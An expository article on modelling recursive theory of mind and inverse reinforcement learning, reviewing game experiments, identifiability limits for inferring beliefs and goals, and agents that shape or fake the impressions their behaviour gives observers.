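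The model assumes that participants are at level 3 and infer their opponent's level from its actions. Participants seemed to learn slowly, so Qu and colleagues gave the evidence less weight than Bayes' rule would:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\Pr(a \mid \theta)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\theta$ is a type of opponent and $a$ is the action it took. With $\gamma = 1$, this is Bayes' rule, and with $\gamma = 0$, the participant learns nothing. The best values of $\gamma$ were 0.164 for the group with a level-0 opponent, 0.049 for level 1 and 0.221 for level 2. If an action is nine times as likely from one type of opponent as from another, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the first type over the second by 9, while updating with $\gamma = 0.049$ multiplies them by only 1.11.

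Qu and colleagues compared two versions of this interactive POMDP with random choice and with weighted fictitious play, which can give less weight to older actions. The participant makes mistakes in both versions but expects the opponent to make them only in the second. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting how well participants chose.

| Model | Level-0 opponent | Level-2 opponent |
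|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0041 | 0.4502 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 0.0123 | 0.0082 |
| Interactive POMDP, participant makes mistakes | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| Interactive POMDP, both make mistakes | 0.0014 | 0.0009 |

The results with the level-2 opponent are good evidence that people can play at level 3. Those with the level-0 opponent are less informative, because even a model of random choice fitted them closely. Qu and colleagues also used each participant's first five choices to set the model's starting beliefs, which gave the model an advantage. Because they fitted the learning rate to whole groups and assumed level 3 for everyone, their analysis does not measure how deeply any one participant could reason.

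A good fit also doesn't mean that people carry out these calculations in their heads. *Modeling Human Recursive Reasoning* explicitly makes no claim that its models are cognitively plausible.

### Ten rounds of trust

*Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) inferred individual people's levels of recursion in a game where both players can earn more by cooperating. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much as she likes.

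The model has three hidden variables for each player: level, planning horizon and guilt. Guilt, written $\alpha$, measures how much a player dislikes ending up with more than the other:

$$r = \text{own money} - \alpha \max(\text{own money} - \text{other's money},\, 0)$$

If the investor sends all 20 units, the trustee has 60 to divide. The last three columns show what some of her options are worth to her.

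| Trustee returns | Trustee keeps | Guilt 0 | Guilt 0.4 | Guilt 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In a single exchange, a trustee with guilt 0.4 does best to keep everything. Over ten rounds, she may return half or more at first so that the investor trusts her and sends more later. To do this, she must plan ahead and be at level 2, because a trustee at a lower level does not expect the investor to learn from her actions. An equal split in an early round could therefore reflect either guilt or strategy. In the last round, generosity can no longer earn her more money, so an equal split is better evidence of guilt.

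Some levels lead to exactly the same behaviour in this game. (Hula and colleagues number the levels from −1, so their numbers are one lower than those used here.) A level-1 trustee thinks the investor never learns, so she has no reason to plan ahead and behaves like a level-0 trustee. A level-2 investor, who expects a level-1 trustee, therefore plays like a level-1 investor, who expects a level-0 trustee. Only level 3 looks different for investors, and only level 2 for trustees. An earlier analysis did not account for this and classified almost all simulated level-2 trustees with low guilt as level 3.

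Before fitting the model to people, Hula and colleagues checked whether it could recover known values from 2,025 simulated games. It recovered guilt very reliably but slightly overestimated trustees' recursion level. The largest errors were in the planning horizon. When the trustee was short-sighted, investors who planned seven rounds ahead often looked as if they planned only two, because planning further gained them nothing.

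Hula and colleagues then fitted the model to data from 195 pairs of people. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to their choices was about 0.31, compared with 0.2 for random choice among the five options. This is clearly better than chance but leaves much of their behaviour unexplained. With only ten choices per player, one person's estimated level could easily be wrong.

All the investors were healthy volunteers, but their partners came from four groups. Investors were at a higher level on average when they played with an anonymous healthy trustee than when the trustee was:

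- someone they had briefly met before the game;
- a person with borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves unstable relationships;
- a healthy person whose socio-economic status matched that of the patients.

The last two groups of investors also did not plan as far ahead as those with an anonymous healthy trustee. Hula and colleagues suggest that people who have met their partner worry less about deception, and that an erratic partner makes it harder to carry out a long plan. If so, an investor's measured level and planning horizon depend partly on the partner. The trustees with borderline personality disorder had lower guilt than the anonymous healthy trustees. An earlier model could not reliably measure this difference because it fitted trustees no better than chance.

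A later developmental study, *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, applied the same kind of model to adults who played as investors. Those who had taken part in an early-childhood programme planned further ahead than those who had not, but this doesn't imply that they reasoned at a higher level of recursion.

### Why one-shot games give different numbers

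Economists often say that people take about 1.5 steps of strategic thinking. This figure comes from *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004), which studied games that people mostly played only once. In one of them, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. In equilibrium, everyone picks 0, but the average in experiments is usually between 20 and 35.

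In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player at step 0 chooses at random, so the average choice at this step is 50. A player at step 1 expects everyone to be at step 0 and picks 33. Players at higher steps expect a mixture of all the steps below their own, in the right proportions. The share of players at step $k$ follows a Poisson distribution,

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. With $\tau = 1.5$, there are one and a half times as many players at step 1 as at step 0. A player at step 2 therefore expects an average of 40 and picks about 27.

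Camerer and colleagues estimated $\tau$ separately for 24 data sets from this number game. The mean was 1.61 and the median 1.30, but the estimates ranged from 0 to 4.9. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 3.0 for one group of Caltech students and 3.7 for game theorists. Across 60 other games, the median was 1.55.

A player at step 1 gives the best reply to random choices, as a level-0 agent in an interactive POMDP does if it treats others as noise. A player at step 2 then corresponds roughly to level 1, and 1.5 steps to about level 0.5 rather than level 1.5.

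The estimates also measure different things. Camerer and colleagues estimate the average level for a population, whereas Hula and colleagues pick the level that best fits each person from a short list. An investor in the trust game can't score below level 1 because that is the lowest level on the list.

The models also differ in what they assume people expect about other players' levels. In the trust-game model, a level-3 investor is certain that the trustee is at level 2, while a player in the cognitive hierarchy model expects a mixture of lower levels. Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017), in *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, tested this by having one group play games and another predict their choices. People often expected a few players to follow a naive strategy and others to give the best reply to it, which supports the mixture assumption.

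Finally, players in a repeated game can begin with a poor guess about the opponent and adjust it, which a one-shot game doesn't allow. But repetition also gives them more to keep track of, and Camerer and colleagues report unpublished estimates below 1 for games in which players had to interpret each other's signals. Camerer and colleagues also found that people sometimes think more steps ahead when asked to predict others' choices, so the questions in the sequential games may have encouraged deeper reasoning.

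### How much does another level help?

People would have little reason to use deeper reasoning if it rarely improved their results. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) tested how much it helps simulated players in three versions of rock–paper–scissors and a bidding game.

In one model, a level-0 player predicts the opponent's next action from past actions, giving more weight to recent ones. A level-1 player also considers what the opponent would do if the opponent predicted the player's actions in this way, and so on for higher levels. A higher-level player keeps track of which level has predicted the opponent best and can act as if it were at a lower level.

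De Weerd and colleagues had players of ordinary rock–paper–scissors face opponents one level lower for 20 rounds, and repeated this 500 times for each combination of learning speeds. Level-1 players usually beat level-0 players, and level-2 players usually beat level-1 players. Level-3 players had only a small advantage over level-2 players. Level-4 players had no advantage over level-3 players, and in those matches the faster learner tended to win.

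One possible reason is that rock–paper–scissors has only three actions, so reasoning at different levels often leads to the same one. De Weerd and colleagues therefore added a version with five actions, each of which loses to exactly one other. Level 3 still had only a small advantage.

They explain this by what happens when a level-2 player meets a level-3 player. The level-2 player's predictions all fail, so it loses confidence in them and goes back to playing like a level-0 player. When the level-3 player adapts, the level-2 player's predictions start to work again. The level-2 player therefore keeps changing its strategy, which makes it hard to exploit.

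In the bidding game, players must plan over five rounds. Each player has tokens worth 1 to 5 and can use each token only once. The higher token wins the round. On a scale from −1 to 1, level-2 players' average score against level-1 players was 0.13 lower than level-1 players' score against level-0 players. Level-3 players scored above 0.1 against level-2 players only when the level-2 players did not learn at all.

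These simulations suggest that people gain little from going beyond level 2 in such games. However, de Weerd and colleagues' players always chose what they thought was the best action, which made them easier to predict than people who make mistakes. In the trust game, a higher level can also fail to help an agent who plans too few rounds ahead. Hula and colleagues simulated a level-3 investor who planned two rounds ahead and a level-2 trustee who planned seven. The trustee exploited the investor for almost the entire game, even though the investor could in principle understand the trustee's deception.

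### What does a low level mean?

A person who plays at level 1 may be unable to reason more deeply, or may think that the opponent is at level 0. In the game with four stops, suppose that Alice can reason at level 2 and thinks there is a 0.7 probability that Bob is at level 0 and a 0.3 probability that he is at level 1. She also expects him to make the move predicted for his level nine times out of ten. Moving on is then worth 6.3 points to her on average, and staying is worth 5, so she moves on, just as a level-1 player would.

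If Bob is really at level 1 and stays at B, Alice should learn from this. If she used Bayes' rule, she would change her strategy after seeing him stay once, but with the learning rate of 0.049 that Qu and colleagues found for people with a level-1 opponent, she would have to see it 13 times. Until then, a researcher who ignored her beliefs would underestimate her level.

Both explanations could account for differences between groups. Game theorists may take more steps in the number game because they find the reasoning easier, or because they are playing against other game theorists. The estimate was about twice as high when the prize was $4 per person as when it was $1. This suggests that people think harder when more money is at stake, though only 14 people played for the larger prize and the confidence intervals overlap.

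Some tasks cannot distinguish between certain levels, such as level-1 and level-2 investors in the trust game, or level-0 and level-1 learners in the card-sorting task that Callaghan and colleagues used. In the card-sorting task, a level-1 learner would model what the teacher believes about the rule, but the teacher always knows the rule, so this adds nothing to a model of the rule itself.

People may also do something simpler than any of these models assume. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* examines matching pennies, in which two players each pick heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. Many children and adults seemed to use theory of mind, but a rule that only reacts to the previous round often described a participant's choices best. Researchers who leave such a rule out of the models they compare may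 assign that person a level of recursion anyway.

Researchers also have to either assume or infer how level-0 players behave. In his survey, Cuzzolin describes BELIEFS, a system that estimates level-0 strategies directly from behaviour.

Changing the opponent tests more directly whether people have reached their limit. *Socially smart software agents entice people* uses the Mod game, in which players choose numbers arranged in a circle and score by choosing the number just above someone else's. People had shown little sign of using higher levels spontaneously in strategic games, but playing against software that used theory of mind could lead them to do so. If someone's level rises against an opponent that uses more levels of recursion, their earlier level was not their limit. If it stays the same, they may have reached their limit or may not yet have noticed that the opponent is different.

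## When does behaviour fail to reveal beliefs and goals?

Watching someone for longer does not always reveal more about what they think. Suppose two hypotheses, $h_1$ and $h_2$, give every act that an observer could see the same probability. These probabilities then cancel out when the observer compares the hypotheses:

$$\frac{P(h_1\mid \text{acts})}{P(h_2\mid \text{acts})}=\frac{P(\text{acts}\mid h_1)}{P(\text{acts}\mid h_2)}\cdot\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}=\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

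If two hypotheses about an agent's beliefs and goals assign the same probability to its observed behaviour, that behaviour does not identify which is true. The observer may rule out other hypotheses, but the odds between these two stay at their prior value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) similarly shows that no estimator can distinguish two rewards that lead to the same distribution of data.

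Beliefs and preferences together usually have far more unknowns than behaviour can determine. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count them for a single agent that can see the whole state. With ten states and three actions, the agent's policy contains 20 independent numbers, while the beliefs and preferences behind it contain 321.

Some hypotheses about an agent's goals predict different behaviour only when the world changes. Suppose Alice goes through a door into the kitchen and eats an apple there, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 times as much. She might get 10 for eating the apple, or she might get 9 for going through the door and then lose 10 if she is in the kitchen and doesn't eat the apple. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, because under either one going through the door is worth 9 and, once there, eating the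 apple is better than not eating it by 10. But if a builder makes the door lead to the garden, going through it is worth nothing under the first hypothesis and still worth 9 under the second.

In general, for any function $h$ of the state, the reward

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,h(s')-h(s)$$

leads to the same behaviour as $r$. In the example, $h$ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. This result carries over to interactive POMDPs, because the added terms cancel over time, except for the one at the start, whatever the other agents do.

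### Different minds behind the same act

A false belief can make a helper act like a well-informed hinderer, as with Sarah and David. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a case in which two different combinations of belief and goal lead to the same action. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat it, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens.

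Suppose Alice wins or loses 10 if she calls and gets 0 if she folds. If she wants the money and thinks she has a 0.95 chance of winning, calling is worth 9 to her. If she wants to lose and thinks she has a 0.05 chance of winning, calling is also worth 9. She is equally likely to call in both cases, however reliably she chooses the more valuable action.

Different beliefs can also lead to the same best action. On the last turn of the tiger game, for example, a player who listens reveals only that it isn't very sure where the tiger is. The softmax choice rule makes these beliefs distinguishable in principle but hardly in practice, since with $\beta = 1$ a player who is 80 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left would open the right-hand door only about once in 60,000 games.

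Different combinations of a player's level and how reliably they choose can produce the same behaviour. In the game with four stops, suppose Alice stays at the first stop 40 per cent of the time. She may be at level 1, value moving on at 8 points and staying at 5, and choose almost at random ($\beta = 0.135$). Or she may be at level 2, think that Bob is probably at level 0, value moving on at 6.3 points and staying at 5, and choose more reliably ($\beta = 0.31$).

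Agents with different levels and different goals can also behave the same way. In the hiding game, suppose a level-0 Alice looks in the cabinet with probability 0.6. A level-1 Bob who wants her to find the apple puts it in the cabinet with probability 0.73 if $\beta = 5$. A level-3 Bob who wants to keep it from her also puts it there with probability 0.73 if $\beta = 2.78$ for everyone in his model.

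In all these cases, the observer considers the true hypothesis. If it doesn't, it can become confident of something false. Suppose Bob has seen Alice step towards the apple, but he isn't thinking about her and always tidies away fruit. An observer who considers only helping and hindering sees him lock away the apple instead of the book five times. If Bob learned nothing new in between, the observer now puts the odds that he is hindering her at about 2,000 to 1. The anomaly checks in *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) might not catch the mistake yet, because a real hinderer would make the same five choices 37 per cent of the time. If the observer had given tidying a prior of 1 per cent, tidying would become the most probable explanation after 20 such choices.

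### Can simplicity separate preferences from irrationality?

The examples so far assume that people tend to choose what they think is best. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who has to infer both what someone wants and how rational they are. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, where the planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. To make the inference as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

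Even then, the person could have any reward at all, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. An obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. But three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person has no preferences and just behaves this way.
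- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which is 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, which is −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Any explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much simpler than these.

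We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its opposite. The softmax choice rule depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by the value of each action, so a hinderer with $\beta = 2$ acts exactly like a helper with $\beta = -2$, who reliably picks the worst way to help. The programs for these two explanations are about the same length.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. This claim is a conjecture, because "reasonable" has no formal definition. They point out that a reasonable explanation would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The comparison also depends on the programming language, and they assume one in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Even if the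 conjecture is wrong, the problem of opposite rewards remains.

To infer a person's goals, even an observer who knows everything the person would do needs an assumption that behaviour alone cannot justify, such as that people usually act in their own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

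An interactive POMDP assumes that its agents choose optimally or follow a softmax rule with a positive $\beta$. If the observer drops this assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to every agent in the nested model. The argument doesn't show that inferences are wrong when the assumption is roughly true.

Evidence about how the agent works internally could also help. In the poker example, Armstrong and Mindermann give two short programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is low. Reading her program would reveal what she wants if its variables represent what their names suggest.

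### When the model of rationality is slightly wrong

No simple assumption about rationality is exactly true of people. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models, including perfect rationality and the softmax choice rule, before an observer infers the wrong reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

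Small changes in how often an agent takes a rare action can greatly change the values an observer infers. If an agent takes one of two options once in 1,000 times, an observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ infers that its value is 6.9 lower than the other's. If the agent takes it once in 10,000 times, the inferred difference is 9.2. A lapse of attention that changes behaviour by less than a tenth of a percentage point can therefore change the inferred difference by 2.3, which is more than the difference of 2 between the values of stepping left and right in the corridor example.

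*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer treatment of the theory, also reviews earlier experiments. Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors, but that better models reduce them. Freedman and colleagues found that mistakes about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic. Bob's choice is a milder case, because an observer who forgets that Bob could have locked away nothing is only slightly less sure that he is hindering Alice.

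*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that assuming the wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward. If an agent's $\beta$ is 1 and the observer assumes 2, every reward comes out half as large, so their proportions are still right. Other departures from the model can bias the inferred reward, and the observer may not notice because the calculation still gives a well-defined answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that this answer need not be the agent's own reward.

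In a nested model, a wrong $\beta$ can be harmful. To work out what Bob concluded from Alice's step to the left, the observer must know how reliable he thinks she is. An error here changes the belief the observer attributes to Bob, not just the scale of his reward. Skalse and Abate's theorems are about single agents, so they are only suggestive for interactive POMDPs. But each extra agent in the model adds another assumption about rationality that could be wrong.

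### What would settle the question?

When an action has several possible explanations, finding out what the person knew often helps most. If Alice could see Bob's cards before deciding, calling with the better hand would show that she wanted the money. In an example from Shi and colleagues, Alice puts away a book on Bob's desk, either to tidy up or to hide it. If the observer had earlier heard Bob ask her where the book was, hiding it would be the better explanation.

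An observer can also learn more about someone's goal by controlling what they see. Suppose the observer initially considers Bob equally likely to be helping or hindering Alice. If the observer makes sure that Bob sees Alice's step before he locks something away, his choice provides 0.32 bits of information about his goal, out of the 1 bit needed to identify it with certainty. If Bob has only a 50 per cent chance of having seen the step, and the observer doesn't know whether he did, his choice provides 0.08 bits. If Bob definitely didn't see it, his choice provides no information about his goal.

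An observer can also watch the same agent in different situations. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments can be enough to identify an agent's reward, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. The proof assumes that the observer knows the agent's beliefs. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, but an observer who assumed this about Sarah could not discover that she was wrong about David.

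Researchers can also start from a known goal and infer the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players wanted to win the game, and inferred what the players believed about their serves. But even a known goal and unlimited data may not be enough to infer an agent's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease. The system knows that a good outcome follows treatment 0 in 40 per cent of cases and treatment 1 in 60 per cent. Patients then start to take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The table shows how often the system could expect a good outcome under two causal models that fit all the earlier data equally well.

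| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, with the second drug | 20% | 80% |
| Model B, with the second drug | 80% | 40% |

An observer can't tell from the earlier data which model the system has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose. In other cases, Bellot and colleagues can prove that a competent agent would not take a particular action, even though the observer can't identify its beliefs. Their agent doesn't model anyone else, but the same problem could arise with Sarah. If David has always reacted the same way, the observer has no evidence of how she thinks he would react to something new.

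In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to infer which of 24 places simulated pedestrians believed were open. If a pedestrian stops going to a favourite place, the network can treat this as evidence that the pedestrian thinks it is closed. A change of taste would have the same effect, but preferences never change in the simulation. The network also learned from examples labelled with the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences, which are not available for real people. Doering and colleagues therefore do not claim that behaviour alone would identify these mental states.

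Games add another source of ambiguity, because what someone does depends on what the others do. Suppose two hunters can each hunt stag or hare, and both hunt stag. If this is an equilibrium, neither would gain by being the only one to switch, but we can't tell how much either would like it if both hunted hare. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses this limit of relying on a single equilibrium.

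Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) proved in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* that watching two players who never change their policies can leave an observer without the information needed to plan well, even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, a ranger wants to know what a poacher values. Suppose the ranger spends half the time patrolling the north. The north is worth 4 to one poacher, minus 2 if the ranger is there, and 8 to another, minus 10 if the ranger is there. It is worth 3 on average to both, so the ranger can't tell them apart. If the ranger patrolled the north all the time, it would be worth 2 to the first poacher and −2 to the second.

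Bergerault and colleagues' method therefore has the ranger choose patrols that reveal more about the poacher. The ranger still loses some reward through uncertainty, but this loss shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many. This result is closer to an interactive POMDP than the single-agent theorems, because the poacher responds to another agent. However, Bergerault and colleagues assume that the poacher knows the ranger's policy, so the ranger has to infer only the poacher's goals, not its beliefs.

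Finally, the observer could ask agents about their beliefs and goals. In the navigation task of *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), actions alone revealed agents' motivations almost perfectly, but their belief systems less than half of the time. These belief systems are broad outlooks rather than beliefs about where things are, so the result is only suggestive here. The paper recommends asking agents to explain their decisions and placing them among other agents, where they may find it harder to stay neutral. But agents can also choose their answers to serve their goals, so someone who is hindering Alice has a reason to say that they are helping.

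### Agents that know they are being watched

Someone who knows that an observer is trying to infer their goal can choose actions for the impression they make. Chandra and colleagues call this inverse inverse planning in their work on animation. In their example, a baby can reach both a candy and a cupcake by going south. An actor who plays the baby and wants the audience to know that it is after the cupcake might go west instead. This is a worse route, but it makes the goal clearer. The actor picks the action

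$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(g \mid a),$$

where $g$ is the goal that the audience should infer, whether or not it is the real one.

The same calculation can be used to design misleading behaviour. Chandra and colleagues asked their program for an animation in which a robot seems helpful for the first half and then turns out to be hindering. The robot pushes a cube of cheese to a tile that it seems to want to reach, then keeps pushing until the cheese is trapped against a wall. Until the twist, a viewer using Bayes' rule would have good reason to think the robot was helping.

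An observer who suspects deception can add the hypothesis that the robot is a hinderer pretending to help. But if the robot pretends perfectly, its early pushes are equally probable whether it is a helper or a hinderer, and the observer has to wait until pretending would stop the robot from getting what it wants.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) measures how much agents reveal when they know someone is watching. In the paper's interactive POMDP, a buyer walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller sees this choice and sets prices for both fruits, and the buyer then buys one.

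Suppose the buyer values the apple at 6 and the orange at 4, but loses 6 by walking to the apple and 4 by walking to the orange. The first choice is then worth 0 either way. If the seller charges 6 for the fruit the buyer chose first and 4 for the other, a buyer who chose the apple first gains nothing from the purchase. A buyer who chose the orange first can buy the apple for 4 and gain 2.

A level-0 buyer ignores the seller, so its first choice of fruit is good evidence of which it prefers. A level-2 buyer expects the seller to infer its preferences from its choice, so it sometimes picks the fruit it likes less. Alon and colleagues found that this reduces the mutual information between the buyer's preferences and its actions, which measures how much the seller can learn from watching. Suppose half of buyers prefer each of two fruits. One choice reveals 0.53 bits about a buyer's preference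 if buyers pick their favourite 90 per cent of the time, but only 0.03 bits if they pick it 60 per cent of the time. A level-3 seller expects the deception and reinterprets or ignores the choice.

An observer can also misread behaviour by being too suspicious. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, give the example of a friend who doesn't wave back at you in the street. The friend may not have seen you, may have decided to ignore you, or may have followed you there to upset you by pretending not to see you. In their simulations of the repeated ultimatum game, receivers who overestimated the senders' sophistication thought that sincere senders were trying to trick them, and so lost money.

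These receivers assumed that any sender that wasn't random was exactly one level below them, so they could not consider a simpler one. Under Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's definition, a level-3 receiver could include a sincere level-0 sender among its hypotheses, but it would still mistake an ordinary low offer for part of a plot unless it gave that sender a high enough prior.
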